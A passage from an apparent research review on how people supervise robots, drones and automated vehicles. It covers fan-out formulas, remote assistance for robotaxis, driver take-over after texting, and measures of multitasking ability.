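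Similar averages may also hide differences between people. Preferences split almost evenly, with 11 of 20 people choosing control switching in the first study and 10 of 20 in the second. Those who chose it often said it gave them more control, while those who chose shared control said it took less effort or worked better with the delay.

Kalliokoski and colleagues suspected that personality might explain the split in preferences, so they gave the second group a questionnaire on locus of control. The scores showed no clear difference, averaging 29.4 for people who preferred shared control and 30.8 for those who preferred switching. But with ten people in each group, a difference must be at least about 1.3 standard deviations for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, so a moderate link could easily have gone unnoticed.

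Comparing the two studies can't show whether spotting animals reduced people's feeling of control. The average rating was slightly higher in the second study, but a gap of about 0.35 points between two groups of 20 could easily be chance. The studies also had different participants, and 30 percent of the second group had never used virtual reality, whereas everyone in the first group had.

The task also changed between the studies. In the first, the ground glowed green near the toxic pools and interference sometimes distorted the picture. The second study replaced the glow with a clicking Geiger counter and removed the interference. The clearer picture could have raised people's sense of control by as much as looking for animals lowered it. People also took longer and went closer to the pools in the second study, but this could be because they were looking for animals or because they could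 no longer see where the danger was.

To measure the effect of the second task, researchers would need to have the same people use both methods with and without the animals, keeping the picture and the warnings the same. This would also let them test whether freeing people's attention helps them keep their sense of control. If it does, adding the animals should reduce that sense less when the robot does the steering.

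## Situation awareness when supervising several robots or vehicles

People can look closely at only one machine at a time, so someone who supervises several is always a little out of date about the others. How many they can manage depends on how soon each machine needs attention again and how long they take to find out what it has been doing.

### Leaving a robot and coming back to it

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, describe this work as a cycle:

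1. The operator attends to one robot until it is working well.
2. The operator turns to another robot or another task. The first robot carries on, but its performance declines as it runs out of instructions or meets something it can't handle.
3. The operator comes back and finds out where the robot is and what it is doing. Its performance may keep falling during this step, because the operator can't yet give it a useful command.
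4. The operator gives it new instructions and its performance recovers.

Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can expect to leave a robot alone before its performance falls below a chosen level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator can expect to spend getting it working well again, including the catching up in step 3. A company that requires high performance must accept shorter neglect times, because its robots fall below the required level sooner.

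If the robots are identical and work independently, the basic formula for fan-out (FO), the number one person can manage, is

FO = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a delivery robot can run by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. During those 60 seconds, the operator can attend to four other robots for 15 seconds each, so the fan-out, or the number of robots one person can operate, is 60/15 + 1 = 5.

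At this limit the operator is always busy, because five 15-second interactions fill the 75-second cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites earlier studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Seventy percent of 75 seconds is 52.5 seconds, which is enough for three robots but not four. Other work takes up the same time, so an operator who spends 15 seconds of each cycle answering messages can manage one robot fewer.

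When robots differ from one another, a separate check is whether the operator can attend to all the others within each robot's neglect time. Suppose two robots can each run alone for 60 seconds and a third for only 20, and each needs 15 seconds of attention. Attending to the first two takes 30 seconds, which is longer than the third can run alone. The average neglect time of about 47 seconds would suggest a fan-out of four, but the operator can't keep even these three robots working properly.

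### Measuring neglect and interaction time

To measure these times, Crandall and colleagues needed people to leave a robot for a known period. In their first experiment, 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes. None of them had driven the robots before. They could work with a robot for as long as they liked, but once they left it, the software locked them out for a random time of up to a minute. Meanwhile they guided a second robot or, if that one was locked too, did two-digit sums. The researchers scored performance as the robot's progress towards its goal divided by the fastest possible progress.

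Each student tried two of three ways of controlling the robot: steering it with a joystick, telling it what to do at the next junction, or giving it a series of points to visit. After 30 seconds alone, a robot that had been given a series of points was still performing at about 40 percent of capacity, while robots controlled the other two ways were making little or no progress. The joystick returned a neglected robot to its best performance fastest, but students had to attend to the robot almost constantly to keep its average performance at even 30 percent.

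In the second experiment, eight students with some experience drove a real robot around a condemned building and played Tetris while they were locked out of the robot's controls. The series of points again held up better under neglect, but junction-by-junction instructions now performed better while people were attending to the robot. The researchers attribute this largely to positioning errors, which sometimes put points marked on the map in the wrong place for the robot. These results describe the robots of 2005. A delivery robot that now drives most of its route unaided must have far longer neglect times, though the same method would still work.

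Crandall and colleagues then tested whether such measurements could predict how well people manage a team of robots. They measured 13 people as before and used the results to predict how long another 24 would take to collect nine goals with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex mazes people with the less autonomous robots finished much sooner than predicted.

Those people had stopped attending to each robot in turn. They spread the robots around the maze, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored the rest. This worked because any robot could collect any goal, whereas the formula assumes that each robot has its own job. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, take this as a sign that people change how they manage a team when the workload gets too high. Overloaded operators may therefore keep up their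 performance by no longer tracking some of the robots. The Seoul operator can't do this, because every robot is delivering a meal to a customer.

The researchers did not measure situation awareness directly. They estimated how long people needed to catch up from how long the robot's performance took to start rising, and they acknowledge that this estimate may not always be accurate.

### Robots that wait

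The basic formula assumes an ideal operator. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list what it takes for granted: robots need help one at a time and get it immediately, the operator is never idle while a robot needs attention, and they always turn to the right robot. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add two kinds of waiting time:

FO = NT / (IT + ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA) + 1

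WTQ is the time a robot spends in a queue while the operator deals with another robot. WTSA is the time it waits because the operator has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise the robot needs help. The Σ signs mean that the waits of each kind are added up. The time a robot waits while the operator is solving its problem already counts as interaction time.

If each robot in the earlier example also waits 10 seconds per interaction before the operator notices it, the fan-out falls from 5 to 60/(15 + 10) + 1 = 3.4, or three robots in practice. Cummings and Mitchell intend even this figure as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction.

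The waiting-time estimates came from a study of 12 people, most of them cadets or officers, who each supervised four simulated military drones. The drones flew themselves to their targets, and participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened, 7 times in one half-hour session and 13 in the other. They also answered questions from a simulated commander as a second task. Each participant used one of four versions of the scheduling display, with three people per version. The simplest version was a table of times. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

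Waiting averaged 264 seconds when the operator lost awareness of the situation, 82 seconds while the operator solved a problem and 35 seconds in queues. Lost awareness accounted for 63 percent of the waiting in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one. Including waiting lowered the predicted fan-out for the busier session by 36 percent with the most automated display and by up to 67 percent with the others.

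One display, designed to prevent overload, highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested how to spread out the work. People who used it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and long queues built up late in the session. Only three people used this display, so others might react differently.

Adding waiting time to the formula always lowers the fan-out, so only the size of the drop is informative, and with three people per display that size is very uncertain. The software also had to infer when operators had lost awareness. It recorded a lost-awareness wait whenever a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing, so it could not distinguish lost awareness from silently working out a new route.

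The waiting times probably also depend on the number of machines. Cummings and Mitchell measured them with four drones. An operator supervising eight would have longer queues and more chances to miss a problem, so applying those measurements to a larger fleet could make it look more manageable than it is.

Goodrich and colleagues more directly studied the failure to notice that a robot needs help. Sixteen people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving sums, and the robot occasionally got stuck. Without an alert, people took longer to deal with a stuck robot if it had been following a series of points than if they had been steering it. The difference disappeared when a beep and a flashing icon alerted them. More autonomy had let people become absorbed in the sums, as it is meant to when they have other work to do.

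### Interruptions while watching robots

*Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* (Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton, 2012) concludes from 53 publications on uncrewed vehicles that supervising more vehicles generally raises workload and lowers situation awareness, but has inconsistent effects on performance. It is similarly unclear whether an additional task harms performance.

Dahiya, Cai and colleagues varied the number of robots and the interruptions in *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks* (2023). Their 39 participants watched recorded video from either four or nine robots driving through a building, and reported any robot that stopped, went round in circles or kept turning from side to side. Each participant did this for two minutes under each of three conditions: no interruptions, interruptions to answer questions about a possibly faulty robot, and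 interruptions to copy out a message to a colleague.

The number of robots had a strong effect on performance. Most people with four robots reported more than 70 percent of the faults, while those with nine reported a smaller share and took longer. Interruptions had no clear effect on either measure, but they raised workload on the NASA-TLX. Messages raised it more than questions about the robots did, and with nine robots the increase from the questions was small enough to be due to chance. People also found it harder to switch to the messages than to the questions, and harder to return to the robots afterwards.

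If a robot failed while the operator was dealing with an interruption, the researchers started timing the response only when the operator came back. For example, if a robot gets stuck five seconds into a 20-second message and the operator reports it four seconds after returning, the recorded response time is four seconds, but the robot has been stuck for 19. The measure leaves out the delay while the operator is away, which is the most obvious way a message could harm the robots. The results therefore don't show that interruptions are harmless to supervision.

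The faults were also easy to recognise from the robots' current behaviour, as Dahiya and colleagues point out, so participants had to remember very little from before the interruption. An interruption would probably reduce situation awareness more for an operator who needs to know why a robot left its route or which street it has already tried.

The messages may have been more tiring because they had nothing to do with the robots, or because copying out up to 85 characters is harder than answering a few questions. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have people type a message about a robot in one condition and an unrelated message of the same length in another.

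Dahiya and colleagues recommend postponing unrelated interruptions, and perhaps having some people monitor the robots while others correct faults. Splitting these jobs would cost an employer more, but the person monitoring would not have to keep looking away.

### Advice on request

Watching robots continuously is a different job from helping them when they ask. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road*, distinguish three activities that people often confuse:

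- Remote monitoring means observing and assessing the data a vehicle sends.
- Remote assistance means giving a vehicle information, advice or permission when it meets a situation it can't manage. The vehicle still does the driving.
- Remote driving means steering, braking and accelerating from a distance.

Shi and colleagues regard monitoring as a precondition for the other two, since an assistant has to look at a street to give sensible advice about it. But the assistant doesn't have to keep watching between requests. Because the vehicle itself requests help, most of the waiting due to lost awareness should disappear, provided the vehicle detects the problem. Requests can still queue, and the assistant starts on each one without having followed the situation.

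*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) reports that German law allows only remote assistance on public roads. The vehicle must be able to reach a safe state by itself and must never need urgent human help. The remote assistant can therefore take time to understand the situation before responding to a request, although the delay may frustrate passengers and drivers behind the vehicle.

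Schrank and colleagues tested a seven-screen workplace designed for this job. The 34 participants had the engineering qualifications the law requires. Each request concerned one simulated vehicle that had stopped at a reflective puddle, behind a parked car or at a closed road. Participants told the vehicle to continue, marked a way round or chose a new route.

To imitate other work, such as helping a second vehicle, participants did a memory task in some of the trials. They heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the previous one or, in the harder version, the one before that. These are the averages across the three situations:

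| Memory task | Self-rated awareness (−5 to 13) | Workload (1 to 21) | Time to accept request | Time to resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 6.5 | 7.0 s | 43 s |
| Easier | 7.1 | 8.7 | 6.2 s | 41 s |
| Harder | 6.0 | 10.3 | 6.1 s | 47 s |

Participants rated their awareness 1.65 points lower with the harder memory task than with no memory task, while the drop with the easier task could be due to chance. Schrank and colleagues conclude that participants kept sufficient awareness even with the harder task, but the ratings don't establish this. They are SART scores, which fall when a task feels more demanding even if people know just as much, and nobody checked what participants knew.

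The times are also hard to interpret because everyone handled the requests first without a memory task and then with one. Practice could therefore explain why people were slightly quicker with the easier memory task than with none, and could also have hidden part of the slowdown caused by the harder one. The difference of about seven seconds in resolution time between the two memory tasks is more reliable, because half the participants did them in each order.

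The memory task was meant to stand in for helping several vehicles, but it occupied people's memory while letting them keep watching the first vehicle, and they had no second street to understand. Two real requests for help would probably interfere with each other more. Schrank and colleagues nonetheless recommend caution about giving remote assistants more duties, and suggest that someone else should talk to the passengers.

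### Several vehicles asking at once

In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 participants with no experience of remote operation guided between one and four simulated vehicles through motorway roadworks. All the requests for help came in at the same moment, and participants had 120 seconds to resolve them. They could control one vehicle in the main window and watch a second vehicle beside it.

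Participants guided vehicles in three ways: drawing a path with the mouse, placing points for the vehicle to follow, or choosing from paths the software suggested. When they received more requests, they missed more of them and left stopped vehicles waiting longer. Average workload, on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four.

Supervising several vehicles is mostly a queueing problem. Four requests in 120 seconds leave 30 seconds for each, so even someone who knows exactly where every vehicle is will keep some of them waiting. Suggested paths helped because they shortened the interaction. At the normal zoom level, getting a vehicle through the roadworks took at least three inputs when participants chose suggested paths, seven when they placed points and ten when they drew the path. With four requests, participants who had to draw paths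 missed far more requests than those who chose from suggestions.

Colley and colleagues relied on records of participants' behaviour rather than asking them what they knew about the vehicles. One measure, how far the vehicles strayed from the middle of a lane, averaged over the distance travelled, was 17 to 34 percent greater with several requests than with one. People could have understood each situation less well, or they could have understood it well but drawn in a hurry.

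When there was more than one request, participants spent over a quarter of their viewing time on the second vehicle's panel and hardly looked at the list of requests. They were apparently trying to keep track of one vehicle while guiding another. The other two vehicles had no live picture on the screen, so participants could know little about them except that they were waiting.

### How many robotaxis one person helps

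Robotaxi companies have published little about how many vehicles each remote worker handles. The clearest figure comes from Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026), which reports about 70 assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. Human Progress, a website that presents the Waymo figure as evidence of how independent the cars are, reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed this requirement.

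The two ratios describe different jobs if the Chinese operators had to watch their vehicles and Waymo's agents only answer requests. The ratio of 43 also isn't a fan-out as defined by the formula, because some of the 3,000 vehicles are presumably parked or charging at any given time, and the ratio doesn't measure how much work each vehicle creates.

Waymo's other figures allow a rough estimate of how often an agent might get a request. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide over 400,000 rides in that time, or about 34 per agent-hour. If one ride in a hundred led to a request, an agent would get one about every three hours, and boredom would be the main problem. If every ride led to one, an agent's requests would average less than two minutes apart.

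Nobody outside the companies can tell how often remote workers help autonomous vehicles. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for this information, and all seven refused to give it, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). He has urged federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

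Markey also asked in his letter how long a vehicle waits for a person to start dealing with its request for help. His office's report gives only signal delays, the time data takes to travel between vehicle and worker. Waymo's average was 150 milliseconds for its workers in the United States and 250 for those abroad, while May Mobility gave a worst case of 500. These figures don't include the time a request waits in a queue, which could be hundreds of times longer.

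If a power cut knocked out the traffic lights, 300 cars might request help at the same time. Schrank's participants took about 30 seconds to let a car drive past a puddle. With 70 agents working at that speed, the last 20 cars would wait two minutes before an agent looked at them, and longer if each agent needed time to work out which junction they were seeing. A signal delay of a quarter of a second would be negligible compared with that wait.

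The companies say that safety doesn't depend on a worker responding quickly. The driverless-truck company Aurora gave no ratio of workers to vehicles when asked for one, but said that a truck whose request goes unanswered will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). A robotaxi in a narrow street may have nowhere to pull off, and can then hold up traffic even if it is safe.

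Aurora also restricts personal devices and irrelevant conversation in the room where its remote workers do 12-hour shifts, and it requires them to leave their desks during breaks. These rules protect workers from distraction, but they don't relieve boredom if requests are rare.

The companies describe remote workers mainly as advisers, though the limits of the job vary. Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some of Waymo's US staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour to get it out of a traffic lane, but have done so only in training. A worker driving one car can't look after 42 others, so even occasional remote driving leaves fewer people to answer requests.

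Advice can also give a person a good deal of actual control. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that federal accident investigators found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Yet every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The report doesn't establish whether the worker misread the scene, saw an outdated picture or didn't know the rule. Each problem would need a different remedy, and only the first two are failures of situation awareness.

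### Felt control in these studies

None of the experiments in this section measured how much control people felt they had. Crandall, Goodrich and their colleagues mainly measured how well the robots performed, and Cummings and Mitchell measured how long the drones waited. The three more recent experiments included workload ratings, and Schrank and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own awareness.

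Colley and colleagues came closest to measuring sense of control, with a usability questionnaire that includes the statement "I felt very confident using the system." They published only the total scores, which did not clearly differ between any two numbers of requests, although missed requests and workload rose with the number of requests. People might have felt just as much in control with four vehicles as with one, or they might have felt overwhelmed without blaming the software.

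The drone experiment was a missed opportunity to test whether people can still feel in control after losing awareness. For minutes at a time, people did nothing while a drone needed their input, presumably because they thought everything was fine. If they also felt fully in control at those moments, that would be strong evidence that they can. Researchers could test this by adding a question about felt control over each machine to the awareness questions they already ask when they pause a simulation.

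## Drivers who do other tasks while the car drives

The driver of a car that steers itself at motorway speed may have only seconds to take over, and may be halfway through a text message at the time, whereas a remote assistant can usually leave a stopped vehicle waiting while they work out what is wrong.

### Partial and conditional automation

What drivers may do while the car drives depends on its level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and step in when needed, without waiting for a signal. At level 3, conditional automation, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to resume driving. A driver who texts is therefore neglecting their job at level 2 but not at level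 3, where safety depends on how well they can stop texting and resume driving.

Drivers can find it hard to tell a partially automated car from a conditionally automated one, because both may hold their lane and distance for long stretches without help. In their 2019 review of agency in driving automation, Wen and colleagues suggest that drivers who feel no agency over a partially automated car may treat it as if it were conditionally automated. They cite a study in which reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and look at the road, but people still failed to stop the car from hitting an object, so drivers can evidently watch the road without supervising the car.

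### Supervising drivers who look away

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, a hands-free partial automation system. Another driver had already changed lanes to avoid the Honda, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The Daily Herald reported that the Ford's driver had only glanced at the road while searching for a charging station, and that the car's monitoring system did not recognise the distraction. NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to this crash and to another BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia eight days later. The Philadelphia driver was probably distracted by a phone but was also impaired by alcohol, so that crash is weaker evidence about distraction.

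Neither crash can show whether automation makes drivers look away more, because nobody knows what these two drivers would have done in an ordinary car. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) compared driving with and without automation among 30 commuters around Salt Lake City who had never used such automation before. Each drove one of five partially automated models, built between 2017 and 2019, for six to eight weeks while cameras filmed them. They could switch the automation on whenever they felt comfortable, except on one randomly chosen day a week, when they had to drive manually. The researchers coded 297 hours of motorway driving, with tape over part of the monitor so that they couldn't see whether the automation was on.

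The commuters texted more with automation on than when they chose to drive manually, but not clearly more than on days when they were required to drive manually. This is probably because they switched the automation off in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, when they also put their phones down. Without the compulsory manual days, the researchers might have attributed the extra texting to the automation.

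The comparison is still uneven because the automated driving was mostly on easy stretches, while the manual days included difficult ones too. This should have made texting look more common with automation, so the lack of a clear difference is mildly reassuring. However, a study of 30 people can miss a moderate effect, and these 30 knew a camera was filming them.

Phone use rose over the weeks whether or not the automation was on. The cars also gave more warnings over time, and some drivers received nearly two a minute and treated them as a nuisance. The extra warnings mainly reflect a looser grip on the wheel, because 29 of the 30 drivers had cars that checked for force on the steering wheel, not for where the driver was looking. They are therefore weak evidence that people gradually stopped watching.

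Surveys reach more drivers but depend on what drivers are willing to admit. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023), in *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers*, questioned 628 users of partial automation in the winter of 2020–21. On average, respondents leaned towards disagreeing that they engaged in other activities while driving (2.29 on a scale from 1 to 5), but "other activities" could mean anything from chatting to watching a film. Only 22 percent said they switched the automation off when they noticed they were getting sleepy.

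People who trusted their car more also reported doing more other tasks while it drove, but the link was weak. Trust and perceived safety together explained 9 percent of the variation in how much people multitasked, and about 1 percent in a larger model that also included personality and driving history. Many respondents came from Tesla charging stations and owners' forums, so the results may not apply to people who use the same functions but have little interest in them.

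### From the alert to steady driving

In conditional automation, the driver may do another task until the car interrupts with a request to take over. *Interrupted by my car?* (Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes take-overs using research on interruptions, much of it from offices. It divides the process into ten stages, from the alert to the driver's return to the other task. The framework comes from a review rather than an experiment, but it shows that the other task can interfere at several points before the driver touches the wheel, and for some time afterwards.

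A driver may miss a visual alert while reading, or an audible one while listening to music. Even a sound they hear may not fully register, since brain recordings suggest that people respond less to unexpected sounds while driving or riding in an automated car. Some drivers look up without an alert because they notice a change such as heavier rain. They probably get through the later stages faster because they already know something about the situation.

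People prefer to leave a task at a natural breakpoint, such as the end of a sentence, and sometimes stay with it even when another task is more urgent. Holding something delays them further. *Non-driving related tasks in highly automated driving* (Wandtner, 2018), a thesis based on four simulator studies, found that tasks occupying both eyes and hands were especially harmful to take-overs, particularly when drivers had to put down an object first. Drivers seemed to know this, because they were stricter about dropping such tasks than about dropping a spoken task that did little harm. They also avoided starting a task shortly before a take-over they could predict.

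A driver can look back at the road almost at once, but needs longer to work out which lane is closing and whether the car behind is about to overtake. How much longer depends on how complex the traffic is and how much of it the driver has been following. A visual task adds to this time mainly by keeping the driver from seeing how the situation developed. A phone conversation leaves the eyes free but still takes some of the driver's attention.

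Pressing the button to take over gives the driver actual control immediately, but steering takes longer to become steady. Janssen and colleagues describe a 2014 simulator study in which drivers took up to 35 to 40 seconds to steer as steadily as people who had been driving manually. This happened even when the take-over was predictable, so distraction can't be the only cause. In another experiment, reactions stayed slower for up to 27 seconds after people finished using a device in the car, long enough to travel 750 metres at 100 kilometres an hour.

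It is less clear which feature of a task does the most harm. The texting study *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* cites an analysis of 129 experiments in which handheld devices delayed take-overs considerably and hands-free tasks only slightly. It also cites an experiment with ten realistic tasks in which mental load worsened steering and speed control after the take-over, while visual and physical demands had no clear effect. Perhaps having their hands occupied mainly delays drivers' take-overs, while mental load mainly worsens their driving afterwards. Wandtner's results fit this only partly, since mental demand also affected take-overs in that work. Some drivers also cope better than others with the same task.

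Handing control back to the car is also risky, because drivers who miss the signal that it has resumed steering may believe they are still in control. Drivers who notice the signal may keep watching the road for a while, which is good for safety but makes it harder to remember where they were in the other task.

### Resuming driving after texting

*Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* reports two simulator experiments, with 24 participants in each, on how people stop texting to take over driving. The car drove itself for a minute at a time on a straight, nearly empty road while participants typed on a phone. It then signaled them to take over within 10 or 30 seconds. An eye tracker recorded whether they went back to the phone after first looking up, which the researchers call interleaving, or looked up only after they had finished with it.

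In the first experiment, participants answered questions about a news item, recalled personal facts or wrote directions to a place they knew. The kind of question did not clearly affect how they left the task. They went back to the phone in about 3 percent of take-overs when they had 10 seconds and 11 percent when they had 30.

In the second experiment, participants played a guessing game by text and were told to prioritize either the game or the driving. Based on estimates from the fitted model, a typical participant with 10 seconds available returned to the phone about 5 percent of the time when told to prioritize driving and 20 percent when told to prioritize the game. With 30 seconds, the estimate was about 45 percent under either instruction.

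The average times after the request, across the short and long deadlines, were:

| | Finished with the phone, then looked up | Went back to the phone |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: first look at the road or controls | 7.3 s | 1.4 s |
| First experiment: took over | 8.0 s | 11.9 s |
| Second experiment: first look at the road or controls | 10.2 s | 3.4 s |
| Second experiment: took over | 11.8 s | 13.3 s |

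People who did not go back to the phone kept texting for seven to ten seconds and then took over within a second or two of looking up, so they had almost no time to understand the traffic before driving. Those who went back to the phone had around ten seconds between their first look and the take-over, and could use part of that time to check the road. Their early look is partly a result of how the group is defined, since nobody can go back to the phone without looking up first.

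The extra time made no clear difference to how steadily people drove in the next 30 seconds. This is unsurprising, because the road was straight and there was nothing to avoid. An early look might have helped a great deal if there had been a closed lane or a stationary car ahead. Every drive also included texting, so the experiments compare ways of leaving the phone but can't show how much harm texting did.

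In the guessing game, people who had already asked three or more questions when the request to take over came were more likely to finish guessing first than people who had asked one or two. They may have disliked leaving a nearly finished task, or they may have been close enough to the answer to finish in time. Either way, the delay depended partly on how far they had got in the game.

### A model of when drivers look back

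Drivers who glance at a touchscreen have to decide when to look up. In the model by Jokinen and colleagues, simulated drivers look back at the road once growing uncertainty about the car's position makes further searching too risky. The model's inputs are the shape of the road, the speed limit, whether the car keeps itself in the middle of the lane (lane-centring), and how many items the driver must search through on the display.

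Three software agents learn by trial and error. One drives, one searches the display, and a supervisor decides which of them can use the eyes. The driving agent loses a point for every tenth of a second off the road, and more points if it strays too far from the speed limit. In training, it repeatedly loses sight of the road for up to five seconds, so it learns to expect losses when it is unsure where the car is. The search agent loses a point for each second of searching and gains points when it finishes.

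The supervisor weights driving points five times as heavily as search points, so half a second off the road loses it 25 points, as much as 25 seconds of searching. Its only inputs are each agent's estimate of its future points and which agent controls the eyes, so it has no direct information about the road or the display.

Moving the eyes between tasks takes 0.2 seconds each way, and the driver sees neither task during that time, so switching very often wastes time. When the eyes return to the road, the driving agent combines what it sees with its estimate of where the car should be, and may need several observations to reduce the uncertainty in that estimate. At higher speeds and on curves, the expected driving points fall faster while the driver looks away from the road, so the driver looks back sooner.

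Jokinen and colleagues first compared the model with people in a driving simulator, who searched displays of six or nine items while driving at 60 or 120 kilometres an hour. Across eight conditions, the model accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average glance length and 93 percent of the variation in search time, but only 53 percent of the variation in how far the car strayed sideways. They had adjusted the model's noise settings to the same data, so a good fit is unsurprising.

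The test on real roads was stricter because it kept the model's settings unchanged. The data came from 27,676 periods of touchscreen use in the Mercedes test cars, and the model accounted for 97 percent of the variation in glance length. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because it seems to be based on only six averages, with lane-centring on and off in each of three speed ranges. The typical error was 1.7, compared with 0.11 in the simulator. If both figures are in seconds, the model predicts how glances change with speed and automation much better than how long they last.

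The simulated road also has no other cars on it. Drivers lose points only for leaving the road or driving at the wrong speed, so when the car keeps itself in the lane, it makes sense to look away for longer. On a real motorway, lane-centring doesn't stop the car from hitting a stationary car ahead. After hundreds of uneventful glances, drivers could adapt to how their car holds the lane but be unprepared for the rare hazard it can't handle. The San Antonio crash would fit this explanation, although the model wasn't built to explain crashes and doesn't cover cases where the car alerts the driver to take over.

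### Felt control in the driver's seat

The expected points in this model don't measure how much control drivers feel, and nobody asked the drivers of the Mercedes cars how much they felt. In a 2019 review, Wen and colleagues argue that drivers may compare the car's movement with what they intended, so they could still feel in control if the car brakes when they want it to. If they instead strictly compared each command with its result, they should feel less in control, because a car that helps with steering rarely moves exactly as the driver's own commands would predict.

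Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, applied this idea to emergency braking. Nineteen young men drove a simulator at about 60 kilometres an hour. Another car cut in 30 metres ahead and suddenly slowed to 47 or 29 kilometres an hour. When it slowed to 29, a driver who did nothing would have hit it in about three and a half seconds. In half of the 40 trials, the computer started braking after a tenth of a second, while people in pilot tests took about seven-tenths. Participants did not know about this help. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had felt over their car's speed and how well they had driven.

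Average control ratings were above 5.1 in every condition and nearly the same with and without help. Participants rated their own driving higher when the computer had helped, and they did keep a steadier speed afterwards. An earlier driving study by the same group found that automation clearly lowered the sense of control, so Wen and colleagues conclude that assistance can preserve it by sharing the driver's intention.

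The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The computer always did what the driver wanted, so there was no conflicting assistance to compare it with. The help also lasted four seconds at most, and participants may not have noticed it. Their higher performance ratings suggest that they felt some difference in how the car moved, but apparently they attributed it to their own skill. People who know that their car brakes for them might give different answers. The result also counts slightly against the theory that people infer control from success, since participants thought they had done better but did not feel more in control.

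None of the driving studies described here both varies a secondary task and measures how much control the driver feels during the same drive, so they can't show whether a driver who is texting feels less in control of the car. Participants in the braking experiment had no secondary task, and nobody asked participants in the texting experiments about control.

The laboratory results suggest the effect could be small. Remembering more digits lowered people's sense of control over a moving dot when they had no set goal, but not when they could see whether they were reaching one. A driver can see at a glance that the car is still in its lane, and that alone might make them feel in control. But texting, unlike remembering digits, takes the driver's eyes off the road, so the two tasks are only roughly comparable.

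A direct test would have the same people ride in a simulated car with and without a texting task, while the car behaved identically both times. Asking them to rate their sense of control during the drive would add another task, so they would have to give ratings at the end of short stretches. Researchers could avoid these questions by recording brain activity. The 2019 review describes a brain rhythm that weakens when people feel in control of a continuous movement, but it also weakens with selective attention, so a text message could change the signal without changing how much control the driver feels. Researchers would also need to ask what drivers knew about the traffic, to find out whether people who lose track of the road feel less in control of the car.

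## Individual differences in multitasking ability

Drivers don't all cope equally well with the same alert in the same traffic. In *Highly automated driving* (December 2025), Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues analysed how 113 people dealt with the same sudden take-over request in a simulator. Sixty-three avoided a collision and 50 crashed. Employers choosing remote operators would like to predict who will cope, but "good at multitasking" can mean several things, and a person can be good in one sense and poor in another.

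### Four meanings of multitasking capacity

Researchers use at least four kinds of measure:

- Multitasking ability is how well people perform several tasks together in a test.
- Working memory capacity is how much people can hold in mind while using it. In the Corsi task, squares light up one after another on a grid and people repeat the order. The sequence gets longer until they fail twice in a row.
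- Self-rated attentional control is how well people think they can focus and shift their attention. The usual questionnaire, the Attentional Control Scale, has about 20 items.
- A liking for multitasking, which psychologists call polychronicity, is a preference for having several things under way at once. Researchers measure it with questionnaires too.

Even a test of combined tasks can rank people either by how well they perform while multitasking or by how little their performance drops compared with doing one task alone. Suppose one operator spots 40 robot faults when only watching and 30 when also answering messages, while another spots 24 and 22. The second operator's count falls by only 8 percent, compared with 25 percent for the first, but the first still catches more faults while multitasking. An employer would therefore prefer the first operator, even though a researcher studying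 how much multitasking reduces performance would rank the second higher.

Scores on the attentional control questionnaire seem to have little to do with tested ability. Todd, Notebaert and Clarke (2020), in *Does the attentional control scale measure attentional control?*, compared them with performance on the antisaccade task, in which people must look away from something that suddenly appears on a screen. Among 207 people, scores and performance correlated at only 0.03 to 0.08. The data were about 6 to 11 times as likely if the two were unrelated as if they were related. In another sample, of 125 undergraduates, questionnaire scores did not clearly correlate with tests of working memory either.

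Short laboratory tests often measure individual differences poorly, which would weaken any correlation. But performance on the antisaccade task did correlate with anxiety and stress (both about −0.19), so the task measured some real differences between people.

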